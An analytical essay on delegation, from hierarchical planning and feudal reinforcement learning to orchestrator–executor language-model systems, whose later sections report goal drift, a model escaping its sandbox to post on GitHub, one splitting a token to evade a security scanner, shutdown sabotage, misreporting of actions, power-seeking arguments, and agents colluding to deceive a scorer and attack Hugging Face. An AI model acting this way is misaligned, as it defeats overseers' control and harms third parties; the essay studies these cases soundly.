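Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, say that a set of levels has the *downward refinement property* if, whenever the problem has a solution, every abstract plan that works at its own level can be refined into one that works in full detail. Anyone who delegates details would want this property, because the abstract plan never has to be changed afterward. The robot with ordinary doors has it, but the robot with the breakable key doesn't, because a route through two locked doors looks correct in the abstract but has no detailed version that works, even if a longer route would have worked.

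Designers can rarely guarantee the property, according to *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), which describes a widely used planning program. Bacchus and Yang also say that practical problems do not often have it, so they worked out what happens when a plan at one level has only some chance of a refinement at the next. They found that the search does not get steadily harder as that chance falls.

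Take an 81-step plan with four levels. The program first finds a plan of 3 steps, then refines it to 9, 27 and finally 81, solving a small three-step problem, or "gap", for each step it expands. If every refinement works, it solves 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 gaps. Suppose also that each plan has ten candidate refinements and that a full solution exists. Bacchus and Yang's formulas then give these averages:

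| Chance that a plan has a refinement | Average number of gaps to solve |
|---|---|
| 100% | 40 |
| 90% | 323 |
| 50% | 927 |
| 10% | 440 |
| 1% | 231 |

When the chance is very low, most plans fail, but they fail almost at once and waste little work. In the middle of the range, the program often fills in a plan almost completely before finding that it cannot be completed. Bacchus and Yang warn that the easy region at the low end is of little practical use because it shrinks as the number of candidate refinements grows, and that number is typically large.

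A division that usually works is much worse than one that always works, since even a 90 percent chance makes the search eight times as long in this example. But it can still be far better than no division. With 3 choices at each step, a gap has 27 paths, so 927 gaps have about 25,000 paths, while an undivided search would have 3⁸¹, a number with 39 digits. This comparison again depends on the gaps being independent. In Bacchus and Yang's experiments with ABSTRIPS and another planner, using levels sometimes slowed the search when most abstract plans had no refinement.

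Levels also typically work better when the lower ones are more likely to succeed than the higher ones, because a plan that is going to fail then tends to fail early. This is a reason to settle some apparently minor matters at the top. If a city might refuse permission for ovens in its shopping streets, the bakery's owners should find out before they decide to open a chain of shops.

### Keeping what is already settled

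A detail can also undo something that the plan had already achieved, even if the plan remains possible. Knoblock (1994), in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, calls the property that rules this out *ordered monotonicity*. Levels have this property if no refinement of an abstract plan changes the conditions that the plan established. His program ALPINE finds such levels from the description of a problem, and took between 0.3 and 4.5 seconds to do so in his tests.

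Ordered monotonicity does not guarantee that a refinement exists. The robot with the breakable key might never undo anything and still fail to reach the storeroom. Without downward refinement, a subordinate may report that the plan can't be done, whereas without ordered monotonicity he may carry out every step and destroy something the plan relied on, as the purchasing software did when its orders made the firm lose its second supplier.

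Knoblock's door example shows how much the levels depend on the goal. If the robot only has to move boxes between rooms, doors are a detail, since it can open them as it goes. If the goal is to close a particular door, the state of the doors is no longer a detail, because the robot may have to plan a route to it. This supports part of what Rühle said about Clausewitz's distinction, that nothing is tactical in itself. But once the goal is fixed, whether the robot can leave the doors until later does not depend on viewpoint, and ALPINE can often determine the answer.

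Levels can have both properties and still be bad ones. Backstrom and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, constructed a problem that works like a stack of switches in pairs. All the switches start off, and the aim is to turn on both switches in the top pair. A left-hand switch moves only while both switches in the pair below are on, and a right-hand switch moves only while both are off. (The bottom pair moves freely.)

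A planner that starts with the right-hand switch can flip it at once, since everything below is off. It then turns on the pair below and flips the left-hand switch. If it starts with the left-hand switch, it must turn the lower pair on, flip the switch, and then turn the lower pair off again before it can flip the right-hand one. This repeats at every pair further down, so each added pair roughly doubles the number of moves. With ten pairs, the good order takes 20 moves and the bad one takes 2,046.

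Neither order ever forces the planner to revise an abstract plan or undo what the plan achieved. ALPINE therefore has no basis for choosing between them. Neither does HIGHPOINT, Bacchus and Yang's improved version, which estimates how often refinement succeeds and would put the rate at 100 percent for both orders. Backstrom and Jonsson also proved that reliably picking the best order is computationally very hard. They designed this planning problem to be awkward, so it is weak evidence of how often such cases arise in practice. Still, a manager whose staff carry out every instruction without complaint can't conclude from this that she divided the work well.

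### Guarantees about steps nobody has worked out

It would help a planner to have a description of what an abstract step can achieve before working out how. In 2007 and 2008 Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe developed such descriptions, which they called "angelic". The planner will choose how to carry out an abstract step, so one good way is enough, whereas a cautious planner has to allow for the worst when an action's outcome depends on the weather.

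Suppose the bakery's plan includes the step "drive the bread to the hotel" but nobody has picked a route. The dispatcher doesn't know which route is best, but she knows that the best one will get the van there between 11.10 and 11.40. If the hotel needs its bread by noon, she can commit to the plan now and leave the route to the driver. If the hotel needs it by 11.00, she can reject the plan without looking at any routes. She has to examine the routes only if the deadline falls between 11.10 and 11.40.

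Few problems have downward refinement because it requires every abstract plan to work. Angelic descriptions require less. They identify which plans are certain to work and which can't, so a planner can separate the levels for those plans even if the whole problem doesn't divide cleanly. Someone still has to supply correct limits for these descriptions. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (2018) applies the idea to robots that must choose both what to do and how to move, and sets out conditions under which a planner can refine and discard plans in any order without losing the best one.

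Two subordinates can work separately if each can choose his method without checking with the other. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) proves when this is safe for plans in a formal logic. If the high-level description is a "sound abstraction" of the low-level one, a planner can choose the refinement of each step independently, and the resulting plan is certain to reach the goal. The paper also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for soundness, so a system designer can check whether the levels separate. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) covers actions with uncertain outcomes. In its example, one high-level action consists of driving somewhere and attempting a repair if necessary, and some low-level strategy carries out the high-level strategy for reaching a destination.

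A language model can pass a planning test without showing that it can separate the levels of a plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes a setup in which a model proposes one concrete action at a time and a critic reviews each proposal before it takes effect. A single action whose preconditions don't hold ends the attempt, and the model may also declare that the goal is impossible. These rules strictly test whether a model tracks preconditions, but they don't require it to commit to an abstract plan. Every action in a sequence can be valid even if later actions undo the progress made by earlier ones.

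### Fast parts and slow parts

Planning research deals with exact lists of actions. Herbert Simon's earlier account of levels is rougher but also applies to firms, machines and living things. In "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962), he called a system *nearly decomposable* if interactions are strong and fast within each part but weak and slow between parts.

Simon's illustration was a building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, but the rooms may take days to match one another. Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature ten minutes ahead can ignore the other rooms, while someone predicting how the building will change over a week needs only the average temperature of each room.

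An organisation has good reason to have levels when some things change slowly and others change fast. The people responsible for the slow changes can work with totals and averages, and those responsible for the fast ones can treat everything slow as fixed. But totals and averages are reliable only if the fast changes mostly cancel out. Suppose a bakery expects to sell 1,000 loaves a day and typically misses by 100, at random in either direction. Most of the misses cancel over time, so the error in total sales grows only with the square root of the number of days. After 100 days it is typically about 1,000 loaves (100 × √100), or 1 percent of expected sales. If sales instead fall short by 100 every day, the error grows in proportion to the number of days and reaches 10,000 loaves, or 10 percent.

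The purchasing software's managers could reasonably ignore individual orders only as long as the differences between them evened out. These differences did not even out, because the orders kept moving business away from the more expensive supplier and never moved it back.

Averages can mislead even when the errors cancel, if the slow part reacts to extremes. A supplier with little cash may close after two months without an order, even if its orders for the whole year would have been enough to keep it open. The fast part can also change the connections between the parts. If a fire in one cubicle burns through the wall, nobody can predict what will happen in the next room without knowing about the fire. The second supplier's closure had a similar effect, because it left the factory dependent on a single company.

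### A property of the problem

Simon's property comes in degrees, because it depends on how much stronger and faster the links within parts are than the links between them. Downward refinement either holds or doesn't, although Bacchus and Yang also make it a matter of degree by using the probability that a plan can be refined. Under either property, whether a division works depends on the task, and an organisation can't change that by giving someone authority. A firm may let each driver choose his own delivery times, but if two vans arrive at nine and the hotel has one loading bay, one of them will have to wait. The bakery's choices weren't independent either, because the best oven depended on the choice of bread.

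People choose a problem's levels when they choose which details to leave out, and the cube shows how much a better choice of unit can achieve, but they can't decide whether the resulting division works. For example, ignoring locks when planning the robot's route is a mistake if the key can break.

Only some problems have a real boundary between levels, and having one doesn't settle which side of it to call "strategy". The 81-step plan has four levels, and a delegator could hand over the work at any of the three boundaries between them.

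The proofs also need a complete list of actions and their effects, which organisations seldom have. The firm with two suppliers, for instance, didn't know how many orders the second supplier needed to stay in business.

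## Whether lower-level agents keep to the goals set above them

A program without a complete list of actions and their effects can still learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward after it acts and gradually comes to prefer actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers have arranged such programs in levels, so that higher levels set tasks and lower levels learn to do them. A lower level can learn its task perfectly and still lead the whole program away from its goal.

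### Learning to obey

Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), divided a maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and gave every area a manager. A manager can order the one below it to go north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal inside the current area, but only the lowest level moves through the maze.

Managers follow two rules. Under "reward hiding", a manager rewards a subordinate for carrying out an order, even if the order didn't help with the manager's own task. A subordinate that fails to carry it out gets no reward, even if it happens to find what the manager was looking for. Under "information hiding", a subordinate doesn't know what task its manager received, and the manager's superior doesn't know how the manager carried it out.

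The lower levels can become competent before anyone has found the goal, and their skills remain useful if the goal moves. This is close to what people hope for when they keep the strategy and delegate the tactics. In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal program was slower than an ordinary one at first and much faster later, though Dayan and Hinton did little to tune either.

But obedience can lead to worse choices. In one place the program went north when south was better, because of how the maze was divided. Dayan and Hinton also point out that a subordinate with information about the task two levels up could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. If every subordinate had all the information, though, each would face the whole problem, and dividing the work into levels would not reduce it.

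Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, describe a more general building block called an option, a reusable piece of behaviour with three parts: the situations in which it can start, a rule for choosing actions, and a condition for stopping. An option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door, consists of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and stops when the door is open. A higher level can then choose "open the door" as if it were one action. Normally the higher level chooses again only when an option ends, but Sutton and colleagues show that a program can do better than it planned if the higher level checks on options partway through and can interrupt them.

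### The nearest door

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes MAXQ, a method in which a programmer divides a task into subtasks and gives each one an end condition and, if necessary, its own reward. Dietterich calls a program *recursively optimal* if it does each subtask as well as possible on that subtask's own terms, given how it does the subtasks below it. A program is *hierarchically optimal* if it gets the best total result that the hierarchy allows.

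Suppose a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and then reach a goal in the next room:

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Far | 4 | 3 | 7 |

If a subtask rewards the robot only for leaving the room quickly, the robot will use the near door, and the whole journey will take 11 steps. The result is recursively optimal because the robot has completed the subtask in the best way. It isn't hierarchically optimal, because the same two subtasks could have produced a journey of 7 steps. Dietterich's example has the same layout with different distances.

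Designers accept the weaker standard because a subtask that doesn't depend on what comes next is easier to reuse. A robot that learns once how to leave a room can use that skill whatever its destination. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that MAXQ also lets a designer make exceptions by giving a particular subtask extra information, such as the destination.

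The programmer can also assign a penalty to each door. If the penalty is 9 for finishing at the near door and 3 for finishing at the far one, the robot adds each penalty to the distance to that door, compares 2 + 9 with 4 + 3, and picks the far door by itself. But these penalties are the distances that remain after each door, so the programmer has to know something about the second half of the journey before delegating the first. Dietterich describes a method that starts with guessed penalties and corrects them, but it has to solve the whole learning problem repeatedly and is not always faster than learning without levels.

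A careless definition of success can prevent the robot from ever reaching the goal, rather than just lengthening its route. Suppose the robot can also walk back to the first room, and the programmer counts the subtask in the second room as finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. A door is nearer than the goal from most squares, so the robot moves back and forth between the rooms forever, completing every subtask without reaching the goal.

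The order "leave the room" involves strategy as well as tactics, because the choice of door adds four steps to the journey. A manager who delegates that choice also has to pass down some of the strategy by giving each door a value. The purchasing software that lost its firm a second supplier had no such value to work with. The firm could have penalized the software for ending a month with only one working supplier, but somebody would first have had to work out what the second supplier was worth.

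### Three ways to go wrong

Language-model systems often have similar levels. One model, the orchestrator, divides a task among other models or fresh copies of itself, called executors or sub-agents. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes such a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its sub-agents can't see the orchestrator's conversation and have only the instructions, notes and files they receive. The orchestrator can attach useful background, such as a list of statements already known to be false. Limiting what sub-agents see is another case of information hiding, but here the instructions are in English and may be vague.

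Suppose an orchestrator delegates the purchase of a component to an executor, and the firm loses its second supplier. The orchestrator may have left the supplier out of its instructions. Or it may have mentioned the supplier, but the executor stopped acting on that instruction after a hundred orders. Or the executor may have dropped the supplier knowing it had no authority to. A more obedient executor would have prevented the loss in the last case but not in the first.

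### Instructions that change on the way

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested how well orchestrators pass on simple requests. They asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for facts such as the publication years of five books or the growth rates of four countries. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, an orchestrator had to send each item to an executor that could search. Both roles used the same model, so weaker executors can't explain the difference between the arrangements.

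The single agent and the orchestrator with executors both averaged 77 percent accuracy on facts older than the models' training data. On newer facts, the single agent got 75 percent and the orchestrator with executors got 66 percent. The drop was especially large for GPT-5 on growth rates for 2025, where its accuracy fell from 89 to 35 percent when it had to delegate.

Orchestrators often added details that were wrong. One needed the year of a new book called *The Calamity Club*, assumed it was a film, and asked its executor for the most notable film of that title. An executor that searches diligently for the film follows its instruction but doesn't help the orchestrator find the book's year.

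Information also got lost on the way back to the orchestrator. One executor couldn't open a World Bank page and didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Another orchestrator rejected a date its executor had found because it remembered a different one. Telling executors to report failed searches helped only a little. The difficulty came from communication. By the standards of planning research, these tasks should have been easy to divide, since the date of one book doesn't depend on the date of another.

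Longer chains don't necessarily garble a message. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) tested models instructed to preserve information as they passed it along a chain, and found no "telephone game" effect with strong models. With a weak model, the result depended much more on the format of the message. Faithful copying also preserved mistakes. In those chains, a false name present at the third handoff was still there at the sixth in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the format.

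Passing on an understanding of a task is harder. For *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text games with hidden rules. A designer could state each game's rules in a 300-character note. One model reached the goal in 95.8 percent of attempts with such a note and in 0.6 percent without it. Liu then compared two setups. In one, a single agent played eight times and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played once each in sequence, and each left a 300-character note for the next.

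The chain finished at about the level the single agent had reached after four attempts. Depending on the model, 19 to 48 percent of what it gained from its history was lost in the notes. Changing agents did not itself cause the loss, since nothing was lost when each new agent received the full record. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries. When the writer of each note could read the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games where it was greatest.

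Liu measured rules that agents had worked out for themselves, so the figures don't apply directly to orders. Orders can often be passed down a hierarchy word for word, but reports going up are usually summaries, and superiors may base their strategy on them. A superior who wants to know how a long task is going should therefore ask for a new summary of the whole record instead of an update to the last summary.

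### Losing the goal during a long task

An agent can receive a good instruction and gradually stop following it, which researchers call *goal drift*. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term for cases where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. In one of its examples, an agent assigned to verify answers accepts only those beyond doubt, even when this delays the task.

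Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. The strongest of the four were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. In one version, the goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agent then came under pressure to pursue profit from news articles and stakeholders' emails, none of which ordered it to change its goal. Other runs reversed the two goals.

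The drift score is how far the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal falls under pressure. If that share is 80 percent without pressure and 60 percent with it, the score is 0.2. Over 30 simulated quarters, agents with a plainly worded goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was emissions and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. Drift fell considerably when the prompt called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other.

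Another experiment is closer to the problem of strategy and tactics, because the researchers told the agent to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to reducing emissions, and to return to emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold. The other models also drifted more by keeping old shares than by buying the wrong new ones.

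Length alone doesn't seem to cause the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with equally long filler, most of the drift disappeared. When they filled it with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests the models were imitating their own earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

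Newer models keep to their goals better under pressure, but some continue drift that another model began. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all except the old GPT-4o mini held to the profit goal for 30 quarters. Then they had each model take over a portfolio after GPT-4o mini had drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

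A firm that replaces a weak agent with a strong one halfway through a task may therefore keep some of the weak agent's mistakes. The experiments used ten runs per condition and results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of models is uncertain. A parallel test in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

Some apparent goal drift comes from what the instruction leaves out. GPT-5-mini recovered fully when the prompt explained that the budget included shares already in the portfolio, but struggled without that explanation. It may have left those shares unsold because it did not interpret the goal as covering them. An observer who saw only the unsold shares might have mistaken this for drift.

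A model's obedience in a short test also doesn't reliably predict its obedience in long tasks. In one short test, Menon and colleagues gave models a goal in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, and then a user message with the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt better than most of the other models, but it drifted from its goal in several of the longer experiments.

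Drift can also depend on what the instruction asks. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that agents readily abandoned constraints that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to compromise those values. Violations tended to increase over time, so checking only at the start of a task would miss many of them. The study did little analysis of causes, so it is hard to know whether the agents lost track of the constraint or chose to violate it.

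### Exceeding authority knowingly

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an incident that occurred when its staff used a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the contest's instructions ask for submissions on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then submitted its results to GitHub.

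OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later records cite it. Posting a result is a plainly tactical action, yet the company could not undo the disclosure.

It is not obvious which failure this was. The model had conflicting instructions, and OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs. But forgetting about Slack doesn't explain why the model spent an hour getting past restrictions meant to stop it.

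In another, clearer case from OpenAI, a model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a security scanner blocked it for using an access token. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and rejoined them later so that the scanner would not recognise the token. It wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

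OpenAI paused access to the long-running model, trained it to remember instructions better, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks, though this is the company's assessment of its own system.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used external tools when that was unsafe. Both reports draw on a *Wall Street Journal* article, and neither shows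 how often this happened or whether the model knew it was exceeding its authority.

The evidence of knowing violations is more direct for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, arguing that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

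The second excuse is that whatever the instructions did not forbid was allowed. But in some tests the institute had told the model that anything not on the list was out of scope, and the model still attacked other simulated targets, so better instructions would not have been enough. However, the tests ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the institute noted that the model might have behaved differently if it had not suspected it was in a simulation.

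OpenAI may find this hard to fix without losing the persistence that users want. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that Jain found it difficult to balance this persistence against staying in scope. A user wants an agent to work around a broken link but to stop at a locked account. Both are obstacles to the task, so an agent that considers only the task has no reason to treat them differently.

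GPT-6.1 Astra also reported its own actions less accurately than its predecessor did. In the 2025 experiments, the goals models stated at the end of a run generally matched how far they had drifted, so asking an agent about its goal was a useful check. That check is much less useful when a model misreports its actions, and a supervisor would need an independent record of them.

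## Choices about goals made while carrying out a task

An agent can change what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) ends up pursuing without disobeying an order or drifting from its goal. One way is specification, where the agent has to make a goal precise because it is too vague to act on. The other is adopting an instrumental subgoal, a goal the agent takes on because it helps with the one it already has.

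### Making a vague goal precise

Suppose the directors of a rail firm tell their operations manager to "improve safety" and give him enough money for one project. He could install barriers at level crossings, which would prevent about two deaths and five other accidents a year. Or he could resurface the platforms, which would prevent 300 falls a year, nearly all of them minor. He should install the barriers if safety means fewer deaths, but resurface the platforms if it means fewer incidents. He can't determine which meaning is right by learning more about barriers and platforms.

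Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, doesn't ask whether to heal. On the usual reading of Aristotle, a manager carrying out a task is only looking for means. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai rejected this view in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962), arguing that deliberation is mainly about weighing ends against each other.

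David Wiggins argued in "Deliberation and Practical Reason" (1975) that Aristotle's Greek phrase usually translated as "means" covers both what would bring an end about and what would count as achieving it. Suppose a manager is told to improve safety. Barriers would cause fewer deaths, but having fewer deaths is part of what safety is. When the manager decides that deaths are what matter, he is deciding about the end, though from outside he seems only to be following orders.

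Henry Richardson turned this into a theory in the 1990s, most fully in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Roughly, a new goal specifies an old one if everything that satisfies the new goal also satisfies the old one, and the new goal adds relevant details, such as who, when or how. "Fewer deaths" fails this condition as a specification of "improve safety", because deaths could fall while serious injuries doubled. "Fewer deaths, with no rise in injuries" comes closer to meeting it.

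The condition helps to distinguish making a goal precise from replacing it. But more than one specification can meet it, and "fewer injuries, with no rise in deaths" is about as good as the last one. The manager can therefore follow his instruction and still choose between results that the directors would rank very differently.

Refinement, as planning researchers use the term, can start only once the goal is definite. A planning program can't check whether a plan to "improve safety" works until someone has specified what counts as safer.

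### Whether administration can leave policy alone

American scholars of government have argued about a similar boundary since Woodrow Wilson, then a professor, published "The Study of Administration" in 1887. Wilson wanted to protect civil servants from party patronage. He argued that politics sets the tasks of administration, but that administrative questions are not political. This is very close to saying that politicians should decide strategy and leave tactics to administrators.

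Frank Goodnow's *Politics and Administration* (1900) described two functions of government, expressing the will of the state and executing it. He thought the functions differed but denied that a government could assign each one entirely to a separate body. His distinction, like Clausewitz's, was between activities, so the same official could do both.

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon proposed separating questions of fact from questions of value. Evidence can answer the factual question of whether barriers would prevent two deaths a year. Deciding whether preventing those deaths is worth more than preventing 300 falls requires a value judgment. Simon knew that most real decisions contain both kinds of question, but on his account the directors could, in principle, settle the values and leave the facts to the manager.

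Dwight Waldo attacked this approach in *The Administrative State* (1948) and debated it with Simon in the *American Political Science Review* in 1952. Waldo thought that administrators could not avoid value judgments by aiming only at efficiency, since efficiency depends on which results and costs somebody has decided to count. For example, the purchasing software that caused its firm to lose a second supplier was efficient by the only measure it used.

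Simon's distinction still works for classifying questions, because evidence can settle the question about barriers but not the one about how much a death matters. It works much less well for dividing labour between the directors and the manager. The directors would have to state in advance how they value deaths, falls, delays and anything else that might come up, and they usually don't learn that two aims conflict until the manager reports that he can't achieve both.

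Legislators have the same difficulty. In 1970 the U.S. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Scientists can estimate how many people will fall ill at each level of pollution, but the agency has to decide what margin is adequate. In *Democratic Autonomy* (2002), Richardson accepts that agencies can't avoid reasoning about ends and asks how the public can take part in it. His view seems more realistic than Wilson's, though a firm that delegates thousands of small tasks can't hold a consultation on each one.

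### Subgoals that suit many different goals

Even an agent with a definite goal may adopt other goals. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources unless someone designed them not to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper and in *Superintelligence* (2014). It is now called *instrumental convergence*, because agents with different final goals would converge on the same means.

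Most goals are easier to reach with more money, computing power or time, and a switched-off agent usually can't reach its goal at all. A capable agent will notice this, so it has a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, even if nobody mentioned either. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the well-known example of an agent that wants only to calculate digits of π and so has a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove potential threats.

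Alexander Turner and four colleagues proved a version of this in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021). Suppose a robot can end up in one of four states, switched off in one and running in the other three. It cares only about where it ends up and gives each state a different value. Four values can be assigned to four states in 24 ways. Being off has the highest value in six of them, and in the other 18 the best plan is to stay on. The general theorem is that if one choice leads to a set of outcomes that contains a copy of the set another choice leads to, plus other outcomes, then the first choice is at least as good for most ways of rearranging the values.

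The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally in a finite environment that it fully knows. A 2022 follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the optimality requirement. "Most" refers to a count of rearrangements, so it doesn't give the probability that a company will train a model with one of those goals. A designer who wants a robot that switches itself off can choose one of the six.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives a different objection. He supposes that an agent's desires are randomly selected and asks which choices rationality then favours. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires, and keeping more choices open for later, but none towards the other items on Bostrom's list. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

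Money usually leaves more choices open, so Gallow's result may imply a bias toward acquiring resources after all. But a bias toward a choice needn't make that choice likely. If an agent has 1,000 options and one is twice as likely as each of the others, the agent will pick it only about once in 500 times.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal.

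These arguments are mostly about agents whose goals we don't know. Someone who delegates a task knows roughly what goal she gave, so she can ask the narrower question of whether the task would be easier with resources or access she hasn't offered. For a hard task the answer is often yes, whatever is true of goals in general.

### Tests on language models

In 2025, Palisade Research, an American group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs.

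Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because the model was told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. On their reading, o3 had only decided which of two instructions mattered more and had not adopted a goal of survival. That would be a case of specification, though a supervisor trying to stop the model would still have met resistance.

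In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson tested whether training by reward makes such subgoals more common. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers published versions from many points in its training. Each version answered the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that covers behaviours such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second model, GPT-4o, scored each answer for signs of instrumental reasoning.

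| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Reward training, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reward training, final version | 11.8% |

The fall by the end is fairly convincing. The final version stopped showing such reasoning on 13 prompts where the first version in the table had shown it, and started on 3 where the first had not. The peak is less certain, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 percent of the answers at step 200. The experiment also cut answers off at a maximum length, so the judges may have seen less of the later versions' conclusions if those versions reasoned for longer.

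One criticism of such benchmarks is that the prompts suggest the behaviour. By the researchers' own count, 41 of the 76 prompts used overtly harmful language. Alparslan and colleagues found that this and two other features of the wording explained about 15 percent of the variation in scores, and that removing the effect of harmful wording left the fall unchanged. This answers the criticism well for the trend, but the wording could still have raised the rates for every version, since all were given the same prompts. The researchers also accept that instrumental reasoning in an answer doesn't show that a model holds the goal.

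Evidence from models that can act is more useful here. AISI, the UK institute that tested GPT-6 Astra, reported in July 2026 that every frontier model it had checked tried at least once to break a task's rules or go outside its bounds, according to AlgeriaTech. Such attempts could still be very rare. Two incidents that month provide more detail.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on a set of security problems called ExploitGym. Each agent was told to break into a target program using only one particular flaw, and that any other approach would fail. Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

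Many agents had tasks they couldn't do. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 problems have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the problems agents discussed with each other. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they had found a way to exchange messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in these exchanges and about 700 joined the attack.

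Their aims changed in steps:

1. They had to get the answer by using the assigned flaw.
2. Within hours they worked out how to produce the answer without using the flaw.
3. They believed that the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained this way, so they looked for a general way to deceive it.
4. To do that, they wanted to learn how the scorer worked.
5. They thought that Hugging Face might hold information about it.

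The belief at the third step was false. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and an agent that just handed in the answer would have passed. So the agents attacked another company to achieve a subgoal they didn't need even to cheat.

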